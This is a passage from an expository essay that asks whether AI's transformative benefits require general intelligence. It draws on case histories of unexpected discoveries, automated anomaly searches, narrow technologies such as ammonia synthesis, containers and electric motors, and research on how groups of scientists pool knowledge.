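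Gans's threshold gives some support to the claim that transformative benefits require general intelligence, because it implies that weaker tools could make research less adventurous. But the threshold concerns how large a gap AI can fill, not how many kinds of task it can do, so a narrow tool might pass it in a single field. AlphaFold 2 may have done so. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures, even though scientists who use AI have tended to study a slightly narrower range of topics overall.

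## Case histories of unexpected discoveries

Some of the most famous discoveries in science began with an observation that didn't fit what people expected. Those who think AI's transformative benefits require general intelligence argue that narrow tools would miss such observations. In their view, a tool reports only what it was built to report, and only a mind with broad understanding can see that an unexpected result matters.

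King (2026) gives this some support in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, pointing out that people choose a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success, and fix the form of its inputs and outputs in advance. If a mould killed the bacteria on one side of a culture plate, for example, a program that counts bacterial colonies would return a lower count and go on to the next plate.

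The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists can recognise an anomaly only against the expectations a theory gives them, and that more precise expectations let them detect smaller departures. He described an experiment in which psychologists showed people playing cards, a few of them in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. When the cards were shown only briefly, people confidently identified the miscoloured ones as ordinary cards. On Kuhn's account, noticing an anomaly depends more on exact knowledge of one field than on breadth, which weakens the argument for a mind with wide understanding.

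Breadth may matter more after an unexpected observation has been made. According to *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2018), the sociologist Robert Merton brought the word "serendipity", meaning unexpected and beneficial discovery, into the social sciences. Merton described it as coming upon an "unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" that leads to new theory. By "strategic" he meant that the observation has wider implications, and he thought this depended on what the observer brought to it. Recognising an anomaly therefore involves noticing a departure from what one expects, ruling out error, and seeing what the departure implies.

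### Penicillin

Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth*, finds several problems with the popular story of Alexander Fleming's discovery, in which mould blew through an open window onto one of his culture plates in 1928 and he saw at once that it killed bacteria. Fleming rarely if ever opened the window, and the mould more likely came from a laboratory downstairs. His first note about the mould dates from almost two months after he supposedly found the plate. And penicillin kills only growing bacteria, so nothing visible happened when other scientists put it on mature colonies.

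Blake compares two reconstructions. Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department, could reproduce Fleming's plate if mould and bacteria arrived at about the same time and the room then stayed below 20°C for four or five days, which let the mould grow first. Weather records show a cold spell at the right time. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein instead suggests that Fleming was testing the mould for lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme he had discovered. Fleming had spent years looking for it in tears, egg white and snail slime. In this account, he was surprised that the mould affected staphylococci, which lysozyme doesn't harm. Blake prefers this version because it requires less luck.

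Either way, seeing that the plate mattered took more than general intelligence. Hare recalled that he and his colleagues "merely glanced at it" and forgot about it. Fleming differed from them mainly in his long interest in substances that destroy bacteria. If Root-Bernstein is right, a routine test for one property led to the discovery, and a narrow tool could run that test on far more samples than Fleming did.

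Turning the observation into a drug took much longer. *The virtue of innovation* notes that two British doctors had seen similar moulds hold back bacteria 58 years before Fleming. Fleming sent his mould to anyone who asked, hoping somebody would isolate penicillin for patients, but according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, nobody made progress for a decade. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, reports that a pathologist in Sheffield successfully treated newborns' eye infections with penicillin in 1930. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team at Oxford didn't show how well it worked in infected mice until 1940. Fleming had seen at least part of what his discovery implied, but he couldn't purify penicillin.

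### The microwave background

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were preparing a horn-shaped antenna to measure faint radio waves from the Milky Way. They found more noise than they could explain, as if the whole sky were glowing at about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Another Bell engineer, Edward Ohm, had found a similar excess in 1961, but his measurements were so uncertain that it could have been an error. Penzias and Wilson had compared the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, so they could trust a difference of a few degrees.

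Penzias and Wilson spent most of a year looking for a mistake. They considered New York City, the atmosphere and the antenna's joints as possible causes, and removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings. Then Penzias mentioned the problem to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard of a calculation by Jim Peebles at Princeton. Peebles belonged to a group that was building a receiver to look for heat left over from the early universe. The two groups published companion papers in 1965, and Penzias and Wilson left the cosmology to the Princeton paper.

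Physicists had predicted this radiation in the 1940s, but Penzias and Wilson didn't know that. Yaqub considers their discovery serendipitous for this reason, unlike the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists were looking for. Nobody involved had to master both antennas and cosmology, because a conversation connected the two groups. A narrow word-matching tool like Swanson's might well have missed the connection, since one group was writing about antenna noise and the other about the early universe.

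### Pulsars

In 1967, Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was using a new radio telescope to find quasars, distant objects whose radio signals twinkle. The telescope produced about 30 metres of paper chart a day, which she read by eye. She noticed a small patch of "scruff" that looked like neither twinkling nor man-made interference. Ross, Copeland and Firestein point out in *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (2024) that she saw it several times before investigating. It always came from the same part of the sky, and a faster recording in November showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart.

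Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, first suspected that the pulses had a human source. The team ruled out satellites and radar echoes from the Moon, and a second telescope picked up the same pulses. They also half-seriously considered aliens, but in December Bell found a similar source elsewhere in the sky, which made that very unlikely. In their 1968 paper, they suggested that the source was a vibrating white dwarf or neutron star, two kinds of very dense star. Thomas Gold, at Cornell, soon argued that it was a spinning neutron star and predicted that it would gradually slow down. Within about a year, observations of a pulsar in the Crab Nebula had confirmed the slowdown.

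A program that sorted every signal into twinkling or interference would have classified the scruff as one or the other. If it could also report that a signal fitted neither category, it would have flagged the pulsar, even with no information about neutron stars. Gold needed much more physics to explain the signal, but someone else could read the charts.

### How often discoveries are unplanned

Yaqub collected hundreds of examples of serendipity and divided them into four types.

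| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Rubber that withstands heat, after Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | Exploring with no particular problem in mind | An existing problem | Saccharin, after a chemist noticed a sweet taste on his hands |
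| Stephanian | Exploring with no particular problem in mind | A problem that came up later | Safety glass, after a chemist dropped a flask lined with a dried film |

He also identifies four things that help such discoveries happen: theory that makes an observation stand out, an observer with the right skills or instruments, errors, and contact with other people. He thinks each is necessary to some degree.

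Ross and colleagues cite estimates of 8.3, 17 and 33 per cent for how common these discoveries are. The lowest estimate comes from commentaries that scientists wrote on their own highly cited papers. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) explain that 17 of 205 commentaries mentioned chance or luck, but only 1 or 2 per cent used the word "serendipity".

By a looser definition, most research has unexpected results. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, used a program to classify more than 1.2 million papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They found that 70 per cent of the papers had at least one subject category that their grant lacked, and 58 per cent did when they merged similar categories. Grants that answered a targeted call were slightly more likely to produce such papers, so directing research at a problem doesn't seem to prevent surprises.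 But a paper can fall into a new category without anyone having observed an anomaly.

By contrast, *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* uses a stricter definition of serendipity and concludes that purely accidental drug discoveries are relatively rare. More often, an accidental observation, frequently in animals, leads to deliberate research on patients.

Scientists may also underreport luck, because journals prefer a tidy account and luck can make an achievement look less impressive. But Ross and colleagues note that people tell stories of serendipity only when they end well. Famous cases therefore can't show how many anomalies turn out to be mistakes, or how many important ones nobody noticed. They also can't show that a narrow tool would have failed, because most of them involved no such tool.

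### Detecting surprises automatically

Of the three parts of recognising an anomaly, detection is the easiest to automate. A program needs a description of normal data and a way to score how badly each observation fits it. Suppose a telescope makes a million observations, five of which contain something new, and noise sets off a false alarm once in a thousand observations. The program will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all five real finds, only about one alarm in 200 will be real. An astronomer who spent an hour checking each alarm would need half a working year.

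A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real finds. The table assumes that noise follows a bell curve and that real finds have the same spread but score four standard deviations higher on average.

| When the alarm sounds | False alarms | Real finds caught, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 3.1 standard deviations | 1,000 | about 4 |
| Score above 4.3 standard deviations | 10 | about 2 |
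| Score above 3.1 in two separate observations | 1 | about 3 |

Repeating an observation works well if the object is still there and the errors are random, but it doesn't help with an error that keeps recurring. For years, astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded brief signals that resembled bursts from space. In 2015 they traced the signals to the observatory's microwave ovens, which leaked radio waves when somebody opened the door before the timer had finished. A program can check for known faults, but somebody first had to think of the ovens as a possible source.

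A high score also does not mean that a surprise is important. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) scored papers by how poorly a language model predicted their text. Evaluators disagreed more about the surprising papers, which also received fewer citations regardless of the journal's standing.

### Searches for the unusual

Astronomers already use programs to search for anomalies. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, of the European Space Agency, used one to rank nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in about two and a half days. They then inspected the highest-ranked images themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them new to the scientific literature. Most were rare examples of known kinds, such as merging galaxies, but a few dozen did not fit any existing class. The program let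 two people search an archive too large for them to look through by eye, and astronomers still did the interpretation.

Particle physicists have a more exact description of what is normal. In a search published in 2019, the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva sorted collisions into more than 700 classes and compared about 100,000 regions of the data with theory. With that many comparisons, some large deviations should appear by chance, and chance could explain all the deviations the physicists found. They had planned to test any that it couldn't explain on a separate set of collisions. The result doesn't show whether the method can find new physics, because there may have been none in the data.

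### What gets thrown away

People who watch the output of narrow tools can notice things the tools weren't designed to find. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was sorting pictures of galaxies by shape for an online project when she noticed a strange blue smudge and asked about it. Her question led astronomers to work out that it was a cloud of gas lit up by a quasar that has since faded.

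Unexpected discoveries depend on somebody looking at the results. AlphaFold's database has more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and a person who spent a minute on each, without sleeping, would need about 380 years. With that much output, people will mostly see what a program selects for them.

No one can notice an anomaly in data that has been deleted. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and each large experiment can keep only a few thousand of those crossings. Automatic filters select them, mostly by criteria that physicists set in advance, and delete the rest. In 2024 the CMS experiment added filters that keep collisions because they look unusual. This reduces the risk of losing an anomaly, though a new particle whose collisions look ordinary could still be lost.

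British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole from ground measurements in 1985, but a NASA satellite had already recorded very low ozone there. NASA's software flagged these readings as possible errors and kept them, contrary to the well-known story that it deleted them. NASA's scientists had noticed the readings by 1984 but hesitated, partly because a ground station at the South Pole reported much higher values, which later proved wrong. The software, a narrow tool, had detected the anomaly, and the scientists delayed because they had to rule out error.

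People also throw away anomalies when they follow a fixed procedure. Yaqub describes how Barry Marshall tried for months to grow bacteria from patients with stomach inflammation. His laboratory discarded any culture plate with no visible growth after two days, the time similar bacteria needed. Over an Easter weekend the plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew. A longer incubation would have avoided the problem, whether a person or a machine checked the plates.

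These cases support the claim that general AI would speed up progress more than they support the claim that narrow tools can't contribute to unexpected discoveries. Narrow tools can flag unexpected results, and people have repeatedly explained such results, sometimes with help from another field. But the explanations took months to years. AI systems that generate hypotheses might suggest explanations sooner, though Penzias and Wilson would still have had to check the antenna.

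## Past technologies that transformed life with narrow capabilities

Many inventions have changed daily life without discovering or explaining anything. Steam engines, electric motors, synthetic fertiliser, vaccines, antibiotics and shipping containers each do a limited job, and none has any intelligence. Opponents of AGI who compare narrow AI systems to cars and airliners rely on such precedents. How well these precedents support their argument depends on what people had to do to get from an invention's first working version to its large effect.

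### Ammonia

Crops need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. In October 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on a way to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, which works as fertiliser. The reaction needs iron, heat and very high pressure.

Haber's apparatus ran for about five hours in front of a visiting BASF chemist on 2 July 1909, according to the geographer Vaclav Smil (1999). The head of BASF's laboratories was horrified that it worked at more than 100 atmospheres, because a vessel at only seven atmospheres had just exploded there. Carl Bosch, who ran the company's nitrogen research, thought the steel industry could make strong enough equipment. He solved the engineering problems, and commercial production began in September 1913.

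*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 a century later, mainly because of ammonia synthesis. It also estimates that nitrogen fertiliser fed 44 per cent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. These percentages depend on a guess that, without the fertiliser, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. If the lack of fertiliser had pushed people to find better alternatives, the true share would be lower, but probably still very large.

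The process has also done great harm. It supplies the raw material for most explosives, and Erisman and colleagues link it to 100 to 150 million deaths in war. Of the roughly 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen that farmers used in 2005, only 17 million ended up in food that people ate, and much of the rest polluted air and water.

### The shipping container

Dockworkers used to load ships one sack, barrel or crate at a time, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its working life in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. The ports accounted for 49 per cent of the cost and the ocean voyage for 24 per cent. Faster ships would have done little to reduce the port costs, which were the largest expense.

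In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who ran an American trucking business, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. He saw that containers would be of limited use without new cranes, ships, ports, trucks and trains. A container crane built in 1959 could load 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times as much as a gang of dockworkers. But companies still used containers of different sizes, so they couldn't easily handle each other's. The International Organization for Standardization adopted common sizes in 1964, after a compromise between American and European interests, and later standardised strength and lifting.

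Shipping containers entered international trade in 1966. By about 1970, dock labour in Britain and Europe handled 30 tons an hour, up from 1.7 in 1965, and the journey between Europe and Australia had fallen from 70 days to 34. Of 157 countries studied, 122 had container ports or rail terminals by 1983.

It is harder to say how much trade containers created. Bernhofen and colleagues compare countries by when they adopted containers and find that trade between rich countries rose by about 1,240 per cent over 15 years. But some of their checks suggest that trade between adopters was already growing at a different rate, so containers may not have caused all of the increase. They also compare goods that fit in containers with goods that don't, among countries that had adopted containers, and find a difference of only about 17 per cent. This second comparison is better evidence of cause, though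 it misses any effect common to both kinds of goods.

### The electric motor

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. American manufacturers waited almost 40 years for a large gain in productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly even as computers spread.

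*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines below. The shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. Machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. When the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

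Most of the first factory owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine and kept the shafts. In textile mills, a single large motor could drive more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could turn off one department while another kept working. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts.

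Unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel where the shafts had been, skylights let in more light, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from manufacturers who had chosen electric drive, so they may exaggerate the typical gain.

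Cheaper power could not have produced such an increase. Powering the machinery accounted for perhaps 5 per cent of a factory's costs, so halving that expense would have saved 2.5 per cent. Getting 25 per cent more output from the same workers and equipment cuts their cost per item by 20 per cent. Charles Jones's estimate that unlimited software would make Americans only 2 per cent richer also starts from a cost share, which is a reason to be careful with it. A similar calculation for factory power in 1900 would have missed the gains from redesigning the factory.

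Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. The gains appeared in nearly every branch of manufacturing, which is consistent with a common cause.

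They attribute the delay partly to most owners having no reason to scrap a factory that still worked, and partly to electricity from power companies becoming much cheaper only after about 1914. They also attribute part of the surge to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had made labour expensive and pushed companies to hire more carefully and keep experienced workers.

### Broad use and broad ability

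Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg applied the term to technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make it easier for their users to invent things. For example, a good electric motor makes it worth redesigning a loom, and sales to loom makers help pay for better motors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote, in a passage that David and Wright quote, that such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions".

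In the economists' term "general-purpose technology", "general" refers to the range of uses, so a technology can qualify even if each device has one narrow ability. Electricity is used almost everywhere, but an electric motor only turns a shaft, and an engineer has to work out how to fit it to a loom, a lathe or a crane. General AI would have a wide range of abilities, so it could do some of the fitting itself.

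Ammonia synthesis is narrow in both senses, since it makes one substance and about four-fifths of that goes into fertiliser. It had an enormous effect because a shortage of nitrogen was limiting how much food people could grow. The shipping container likewise removed a bottleneck that affected most traded goods. The benefit of a narrow AI tool may similarly depend on whether it relieves the constraint holding that benefit back, rather than on how many other things it can do.

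The economists' term "general purpose technology" is also loosely defined. David and Wright worry that proposed lists, which include lasers and the factory system, name too many technologies for all of them to have been revolutionary. These technologies may also be slow to bring gains. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth tended to be lower while electricity and information technology were spreading than in other periods.

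### Grading transformative AI

People have also used past technologies to define transformative AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a charitable funder, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition doesn't specify what kind of AI would bring about the transition. A 2018 definition by the political scientist Michael Horowitz requires AI to go beyond a narrow task, so it excludes narrow tools, however large their effects.

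Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, define transformation by its effects. They call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, and grade it by how many parts of life it affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | Possible route with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Wider use of surveillance or autonomous weapons |
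| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language interfaces, automated decisions |
| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to show clearly in measures of human well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks |

They argue that AI could reach even the top level without matching human intelligence, perhaps as many separate services. But a collection of services that did most economically relevant tasks would, like Drexler's, be close to general AI itself. So their framework clearly supports the case for narrow AI only at the lower two levels. They also note that no technology has clearly reached the top level alone. Past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and AI may be such a cluster.

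A cure for cancer is hard to place on this scale because it would affect only one domain, as changes at the lowest level do, but might raise life expectancy enough to suggest a higher level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that breadth and extremity do not always increase together, but for practical reasons they consider only examples where they do. Their levels also measure how large a change is, not whether it is good, so a high level does not necessarily mean a large benefit.

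### How far the comparison goes

Fertiliser alone shows that a narrow capability can transform how people live, but it can't show that one could cure Alzheimer's disease, which may depend on different tasks. The examples are also all successes, and most narrow inventions change very little.

In each case, people supplied the general intelligence. Bosch worked out how to contain the pressure, McLean saw what other changes container shipping would need, and engineers redesigned factories. Someone who thinks the transformative benefits of AI require general intelligence can therefore say that narrow technology has never transformed anything by itself. A sceptic can accept this, because the usual proposal is for people to keep directing the tools. There is no historical case of general AI doing the same work, so we can't tell directly from history how much time it would have saved.

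Factories first used electric motors in 1883, and an engineer named H. C. Spaulding proposed group drive in 1891. By 1895 some engineers favoured a motor on every machine, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to be driven that way. This became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. A shortage of ideas might therefore explain much of the delay in roughly the first 20 years, but less of it in the next 15, when manufacturers were waiting for old factories to wear out, power to get cheaper and toolmakers to redesign their machines. General AI could have helped with the redesign, and perhaps with making power cheaper, but it would have had more trouble persuading owners to scrap working factories.

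Some narrow technologies have spread quickly. In Britain, the share of suitable cargo that travelled in containers rose from 20 per cent in 1967 to about 80 per cent in 1973. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because it can run on existing information technology. Both narrow and general AI have this advantage.

Whether a wait of decades is acceptable depends on the benefit. For cures, the closest precedent is vaccination. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) models the first 50 years of the World Health Organization's immunisation programme, which began in 1974. It estimates that vaccines saved 154 million lives, or about 3 million a year (Gavi, *New data shows vaccines have saved 154 million lives*). Shattock told ScienceAlert that vaccination against a single disease, measles,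 accounted for 60 per cent of the total benefit. At that rate, even a one-year delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. But the first measles vaccine dates from 1963, eleven years before the programme started, and most children who went unprotected in those years lacked someone to deliver it.

New energy sources may have a deadline too, because many governments aim to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by about 2050. A technology that spread as slowly as the electric motor would miss that date. But existing sources such as solar and nuclear power could deliver much of the cut in emissions, so meeting the deadline may not require a new energy source.

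The case for needing general AI is strongest for economic growth, where speed is itself the benefit. Even in the 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing rose by 76 per cent, productivity in the whole private economy rose by only about 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year. If Jones and Tonetti's calculation is right, narrow machines sustained growth after 1950 but didn't multiply its rate. A cluster of narrow machines did begin a lasting acceleration in the Industrial Revolution, but that acceleration took about a century.

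## Studies of how groups of scientists pool what they know

Nobody who helped to spread the electric motor or the shipping container understood every part of the change. Those who deny that AI's transformative benefits require general intelligence can argue from such cases that combining knowledge has never needed one general mind, because groups regularly work out things that no member could alone. If so, specialists with good narrow tools should be able to combine the knowledge that research needs.

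### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave the best-known account of such a group. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied navigation aboard US Navy ships as a case of distributed cognition, meaning thinking that a group of people and their instruments carry out together, though none of them holds the whole. Near land, a team of up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle:

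1. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at three agreed landmarks and read each one's direction off a compass scale.
2. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each number on an instrument like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
4. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.
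5. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator compares the result with radar and other readings.

The bearing takers don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the land.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but the third reveals mistakes, because a wrong bearing enlarges the triangle the lines form. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that the teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them. One reason was that sailors started out taking bearings and later moved on to recording and plotting, so whoever received a bad number had usually done the job that produced it. Bearing takers often missed their own mistakes because they read out three digits without thinking of them as a direction.

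Today a satellite receiver can do the whole calculation. So once people have settled on a procedure for pooling information, they can sometimes build it into a narrow tool.

The procedure can also stop working, as it did when one ship's gyrocompass failed while the ship was entering harbour. The sights then gave directions only relative to the bow, so the team had to add the magnetic compass heading and two corrections to every bearing. Doing this separately for three bearings takes nine additions, but summing the heading and corrections once and adding the total to each bearing takes five. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that after a chaotic search the team reached an efficient new division of labour. Nobody had planned some parts of it, which arose because each person adapted to his own task.

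This is good evidence that a group can reorganise itself without anyone having an overview. But it worked because everyone on the team could take on a different job when the old one no longer made sense, which a program built to read a gyrocompass couldn't have done.

### From ships to science

The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book for the same symposium, expected the objection that navigation is routine while research has to produce something new. He replied that historians have found the same pattern in major discoveries, which he credits to communities and their instruments.

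In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) explains how scientists can work together without a director. He imagines several helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each works alone on a separate pile of pieces, few pieces in any pile will fit together. If each works alone on a full set, the group does little better than its best member. They do much better when they work in sight of one another, because whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next move. Scientists do this by reading each other's results.

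Polanyi also asks how specialists can agree on what counts as good work when each understands only a tiny part of science. He answers that each can judge the fields next to their own as well. These areas overlap, so a chain of judgements runs from astronomy to medicine. The chain probably works better for maintaining standards than for connecting distant ideas. Penzias and Wilson, for example, learned about the work at Princeton through a chance conversation.

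Polanyi exaggerates when he writes that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill. In a drug trial, for example, every hospital follows the same protocol. His argument also doesn't count against general AI, since many copies of a general system could respond to each other's results as scientists do.

### Dividing the work

Scientists who follow each other's results may still divide the work badly. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. X-rays are more promising, so every chemist sensibly chooses them, and the group fails if only models would have worked.

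In one version of his model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the probability with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly additional people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and *k* is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their probabilities add up. With *N* chemists in total, the best number to put on X-rays is

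*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k* = (4 + 0.69) / 0.4 ≈ 12

The group has a 59 per cent chance of success if all 20 scientists use X-rays, and a 78.5 per cent chance if 12 use X-rays and 8 use models.

Chemists who each want to win a prize can end up split between the methods in nearly the same way. Suppose everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to switch to models would have a 5.4 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until five have moved, which gives the group a 76 per cent chance of success.

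Chemists don't have to care about the best division for this to happen, but they do have to know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon doubt that such models can show that competition for credit divides the work in the best way. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the results qualitatively. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that Weisberg and Muldoon's own rival model contains errors and doesn't establish that dividing the work helps.

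Kitcher's example still shows that one part of integration needs little intelligence. A simple program could divide the chemists between the two methods if it were given the probability that each would work. People would have to think of the methods and estimate those probabilities.

### Relying on what one can't check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, points out that people believe far more than they could check. He argues that an unchecked belief is rational when the person has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if the person couldn't understand the expert's evidence. One of his examples is a particle physics experiment that took 99 physicists and about 280 person-years of work, and needed more kinds of expertise than any one of them had.

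People can rely on narrow tools in a similar way. Biologists, for example, rely on AlphaFold because of its record on proteins whose structures are known. But such a record covers only cases like those tested. An expert faced with an unfamiliar problem can say so and suggest whom to ask, while a program does this only if its makers foresaw the need.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina describes how physicists manage such dependence in experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The experiments had between about a hundred and two thousand members. She found that knowledge belonged to the collaboration more than to any individual. Members held the collaboration together through constant meetings, status reports and informal talk about which equipment, analyses and colleagues they could trust.

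She also observed molecular biology laboratories, where biologists mostly had their own projects and the head of the laboratory connected them. Physicists, by contrast, share a few enormous instruments, which gives them a strong reason to work as one group. Her comparison is a reason not to assume that the search for cures could be organised like an experiment at CERN.

### What groups do well and badly

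The growing burden of knowledge is one reason why research teams have become larger, but size has a cost. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

For a given paper, *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, while a low score suggests that it developed that work further. Papers by smaller teams scored higher, and the same people's papers tended to score lower when they worked in larger teams.

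A paper with a low score can still be important. A 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, scored −0.58, though the work won a Nobel Prize. Long reference lists also tend to lower a paper's score, because they give later papers more chances to cite one of the references. The measure is compatible with Uzzi's finding that larger teams more often cite unusual combinations of journals, since *D* depends on what later researchers cite. If narrow tools let four people do work that used to take forty, research might keep some of the advantages of small teams.

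The Polymath project is a more direct test of whether people can pool ideas quickly. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem. Under the theorem, roughly, if you fill a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, you must complete a line. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments and found the core of a proof.

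Later Polymath projects had mixed results. One reduced a problem posed by Paul Erdős about sequences of plus and minus ones to a special case, then stalled. In 2015 a reader of Terence Tao's blog suggested a link between the problem and something else Tao was working on, and Tao soon completed a proof that used the group's earlier result. In both cases, people combined their knowledge well without a central plan. But they did so by understanding each other's half-finished ideas, and because they were working in mathematics, they didn't have to wait for experiments.

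In simulations published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who repeatedly chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. They updated their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner than less connected groups, but more often settled on the worse method.

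For example, suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures 55 per cent. If a laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients, it has about a 26 per cent chance of curing four or fewer. If every other laboratory hears of such a poor result and stops testing the new treatment, nobody collects the data that would show it is better. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

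Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that the effect appears only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when there are few scientists, small samples and little difference between the methods. Where it occurs, it could be a problem for general AI too, because a million copies of one system that share all their results might all abandon a good idea unless someone told a few of them to keep working on it.

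A simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) seemed to show that a varied group can do better than a group of the best individuals. In it, 2,000 places around a ring each had a random score up to 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved whenever one of them led to a higher score. When one solver got stuck, the next continued from the same place. Ten solvers chosen at random finished about two points higher on average than the ten that did best alone, because the best ones were similar and got stuck in the same places.

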